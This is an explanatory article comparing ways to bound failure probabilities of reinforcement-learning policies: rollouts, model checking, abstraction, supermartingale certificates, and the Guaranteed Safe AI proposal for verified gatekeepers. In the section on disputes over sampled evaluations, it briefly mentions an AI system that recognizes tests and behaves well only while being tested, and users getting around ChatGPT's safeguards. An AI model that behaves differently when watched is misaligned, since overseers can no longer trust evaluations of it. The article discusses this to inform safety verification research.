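Gross and Spieker did not compare their method with rollouts, but we can count the network calls each would need. The exact answer for Avoidance requires the network's output in 15,625 states. Estimating the same probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence could take as many as 9,701 rollouts of up to 100 steps each, or about 970,000 calls. For a model this small, the exact calculation takes fewer network calls than sampling.

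### Abstraction

If positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many equations. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by grouping states into regions, such as rectangles or octagons. Their method has to establish two conditions for every region:

- For each action, the region recorded as its result contains the true next state from every state in the original region.
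- Throughout the region, the network's probability of choosing each action lies between a recorded lower and upper limit.

An optimization program derives the limits from the network's weights. The result is a finite model whose transition probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. Solving this model for the worst case gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a given number of steps, and this bound holds from every state in the starting region.

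In the docking example, suppose the chance of tipping over varies between 0.04 and 0.06 depending on exactly where the robot starts, while the chance of staying put is always 0.15. In the worst case, the robot eventually tips over with probability 0.06/0.85, or about 0.071, so it docks with probability at least 0.929 from any of these positions.

Wide ranges make the bound loose, so Bacci and Parker split any region in which the probability of an action varies too much. For a network that controls a car's distance from the car in front, a finer division into regions lowered the upper bound on the probability of a crash within seven steps from 0.62 to 0.031, but increased the running time from 29 to 152 minutes. A high bound may therefore reflect a coarse analysis rather than a bad policy. For a simpler task, keeping a ball bouncing for 20 steps, the bound was exactly zero, which no number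 of rollouts could establish.

These networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and the horizons of 6 to 20 steps were typically the longest the method could handle in three hours. By the rule of three, about 100 rollouts without a crash would also put the car's crash probability below 0.031, at 95% confidence. But that bound would apply to a randomly drawn start, whereas Bacci and Parker's bound covers the worst start in the region.

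### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale is a random quantity that never increases on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use one to prove that a policy reaches a target without entering an unsafe area first, with probability at least p. The proof consists of a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets four conditions:

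- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is no higher than 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

For a run to enter the unsafe area, V must rise from at most 1 to 1/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, which also limits the gambler's winnings in a confidence sequence, the probability of this is at most 1 − p. V keeps falling on average and can't go below zero, so every run that stays out of the unsafe area eventually reaches the target.

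For the docking robot, V can be 1 at the start, 0 once it has docked and 16 once it has tipped over. After one attempt, the expected value of V is 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 0.95, which is less than 1. The robot therefore tips over with probability at most 1/16 and docks with probability at least 0.9375. Any number below 17 would work in place of 16, and the docking bound approaches the exact answer, 0.941, as that number approaches 17. Checking the bound takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require knowing how the 16 was chosen.

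A similar certificate gives a lower bound on expected reward. It is any function W that is zero after the last step and, at every earlier step, is at most the expected immediate reward plus the expected W of the next state. Working backwards from the last step shows that W at the start is a lower bound on the policy's value.

In continuous systems, a neural network usually represents V, and a separate program checks the conditions on a grid of points. The program covers the states between the points by using limits on how quickly the dynamics, the policy and V can change. This takes a lot of computation for very safe policies. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe area, and such a steep function needs a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024)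 trains the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. It also computes tighter limits on how quickly the networks can change.

Badings and colleagues proved success probabilities of 99.9999% for four systems with two state variables, using policy networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The proofs took 42 to 175 seconds on average. A system with three variables took about eight minutes. For a planar robot, which also has three variables, the method proved 99.99% but not 99.9999%. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts. When a check fails, the method adjusts the policy as well as the certificate, so the proof may apply to a different network from the one the user supplied.

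Finding the certificate V is the hard part. Abate, Contro and colleagues write in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that existing methods do not scale well to large or continuous state spaces. They suggest building V from the value function, which reinforcement learning already provides. Suppose a policy is certain to reach a goal and stay there, and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the goal. Under mild conditions, the highest possible discounted return minus the policy's value function is a valid certificate. For example, if the policy reaches the goal with probability ½ at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, the certificate is 1.82 outside the goal and 0 inside, so it falls to 0.91 on average after one step. Abate and colleagues extend the method to more complicated tasks, but they test it only on small grid worlds, where they can calculate the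 value function exactly. A learned value function contains errors, so someone would still have to check the certificate's condition at every state.

### How the methods compare

| | Rollouts | Model checking | Abstraction | Supermartingale certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | A simulator | All transition probabilities | The dynamics and the network's weights | The dynamics, the noise distribution and the network's weights |
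| What the result covers | Random starts, at a stated confidence | Every reachable state, exactly | Every start in a region, for a few steps | Every start, for unlimited time |
| What drives the cost | Precision and length of runs | Number of reachable states | State variables, steps and network size | State variables and how sharply the functions change |
| Failure probability near zero | At most 3/k after k clean runs | Little extra work | Can prove zero | Below one in a million for small systems |
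| How an outsider checks it | Repeat the test | Check one equation per state | Check each region | Check the four conditions |

Whether sampling or model checking works better usually depends on the number of states. Budde and colleagues obtained a useful lower bound from 100 runs of a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states. Storing one 8-byte floating-point number for each state would take 136 gigabytes. Continuous systems have the same problem as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points for four variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Bounds from covered mass avoid listing every state, but they only help when a few paths carry most of the probability.

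Results from tool competitions are consistent with this. Budde and colleagues report that in QComp, a competition for models with discrete states, well-run statistical model checkers "easily beat" both tools that explore every state and tools that explore only part of the model when the rules accept statistical guarantees. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports that QComp's 2023 edition turned to newer kinds of problem for which the first tools were just appearing. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate, 2025) describes a separate competition for models with continuous states.

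Network size matters only for methods that analyze the network's internals. Gross and Spieker's largest network had two layers and 1,024 neurons, but their method does not limit network size. The largest policies that Badings and colleagues certified had about 33,000 weights. Test runs alone gave a lower bound for the robot policy RT-2, which has billions of weights.

Analytic methods have a clear advantage when an outsider doesn't trust the tester. Each new set of rollouts gives a slightly different bound, and the tester's report can't show whether the tester ran the test five times and kept the best result. An analytic certificate contains the evidence needed to check it, so earlier failed attempts don't affect its validity.

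### Analytic tools have been wrong too

Many model checkers approximate the solution to the equations with *value iteration*, which starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of its equation. For the docking robot, this gives 0.8, then 0.92, then 0.938, and the value soon settles near 0.941. For a long time, model checkers usually stopped once the values hardly changed from one round to the next.

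Suppose a robot docks with probability 0.0000008 at each attempt, tips over with probability 0.0000002 and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually docks with probability 0.8. The first round of value iteration changes the value from 0 to 0.0000008, so a program that stops when changes fall below one in a million stops after that round and returns 0.0000008.

Budde and colleagues note that this stopping rule can produce arbitrarily wrong results and that researchers have since corrected it in many settings. One correction runs a second sequence of values downwards from 1 and stops only when the two sequences nearly meet. For the slow robot, the upper sequence barely moves at first, so the program keeps going. The original rule and the Chow-Robbins rule for sampling have a similar flaw, since both can stop when a number looks stable but is not accurate.

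### Where a sampled bound falls on the verifier scale

The choice between sampling and proof has become part of a debate about how to regulate advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk systems be required to supply a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable behavior, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10.

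| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised or standardized tests |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random details |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, from outside or using the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | Also states how much remains uncovered at any given time |
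| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They argue that strong guarantees require level 8 or above. A Clopper-Pearson bound from rollouts could fit several levels. It comes from random testing, which suggests level 3, but it is an upper bound on the probability of failure, which suggests level 9. However, level 9 requires the true probability to be at or below the bound, and a sampled bound meets this requirement only with probability 1 − δ. Level 8 doesn't quite fit either, because rollouts don't measure how much of the state space they have covered. The covered mass of a search tree does measure this, and the resulting bound holds with certainty, so it meets the wording of both levels.

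Their general definition of a guaranteed safe system is more permissive than the scale, since it allows a "probabilistic bound". Excluding sampled bounds because of δ alone would be hard to justify, because with Hoeffding's inequality, reducing δ from 5% to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many rollouts. At that level, an error is far more likely to come from a fault in the model or the software than from unlucky sampling. The stronger reason to rank a sampled bound lower is that it describes an average over random situations, while a proof can cover every situation in a set.

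Dalrymple and colleagues mention a sampled guarantee as the simplest kind of quantitative evidence. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. The test supports "probably", but with only 63% confidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is three failures per million miles.

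### The dispute over sampled evaluations

Dalrymple and colleagues make the fullest case against relying on sampled evaluations. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple worked when their paper appeared, supports analytic verification through its Safeguarded AI programme.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main objection is that relying on any test means assuming that the tested inputs resemble the ones the system will meet later. People may behave differently around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and powerful AI will create new situations. An adversary can also search for the rare input on which a system fails. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the worst case, a system recognizes the test and behaves well only while it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues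 draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory.

One reply is that errors in the model affect a proof just as they affect rollouts. In the docking example, the equation gave an exact answer because the 0.05 probability of tipping over was exact, but in practice someone has to measure it. If the robot tipped over in 50 of 1,000 real attempts, the 95% interval for that probability is [0.037, 0.065]. Even if the 0.15 is known exactly, the equation then puts the chance of docking between 0.923 and 0.956, an interval slightly wider than the one from 1,000 rollouts.

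The same applies to a policy that recognizes tests. If it behaves well on every camera image in the model and badly on real ones, the proof is still correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They require the world model to include everything relevant to safety and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. If a region of possible images is large enough to contain the real ones, a bound for the whole region covers them too, whether or not the network can tell them apart. Rollouts can't do this, because they need a probability for each image. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can build a model that is broad enough to contain reality but narrow enough to give a useful bound. Bacci and Parker obtained bounds for seven steps for a car following another in a straight line. Nothing comparable exists for a household robot that works from camera images,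 one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples.

Proof is also laborious. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees take a great deal of highly specialized work even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software. Where proof has succeeded, the results have been good. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, cites an American military research project in which formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. But the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size.

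### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The proofs often came with versions that a proof checker such as Lean can verify step by step. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a wrong step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code.

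This weakens the objection about cost, and ARIA has changed its plans accordingly. Its programme began in 2024 to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely, and AI has progressed faster than ARIA expected. The programme has moved £18 million set aside for training AI models into tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

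Making proofs easier to write helps most when a short argument exists but is hard to find. Compilers and operating-system kernels have such arguments because people designed them for reasons that can be used in a proof. There may be no such reasons behind a trained network's behavior. Ammann accepts that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes learned certificates, such as supermartingales, which are much easier to check than to find. A program still has to check the certificate's conditions across the whole state space, and better mathematicians, human or artificial, can't reduce the number of points it must check unless they find a different kind of certificate.

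The proofs also leave the model and the specification as the remaining possible sources of error. Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust these two parts, and wants tools that help people examine them, for example by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. A checker can confirm that a policy tips the robot over in at most 6% of cases in the model, but it can't confirm that the model's floor is as slippery as the real one.

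AI-written proofs can also make sampled bounds more reliable. Several errors in statistical model checking were mathematical or programming mistakes, such as intervals that miss their stated coverage and a bug in the code that divided δ among rounds. A machine-checked proof of the inequality and the program that applies it could rule out both kinds. This is a much smaller task than verifying a neural network, because the statistics are the same whatever policy produced the returns.
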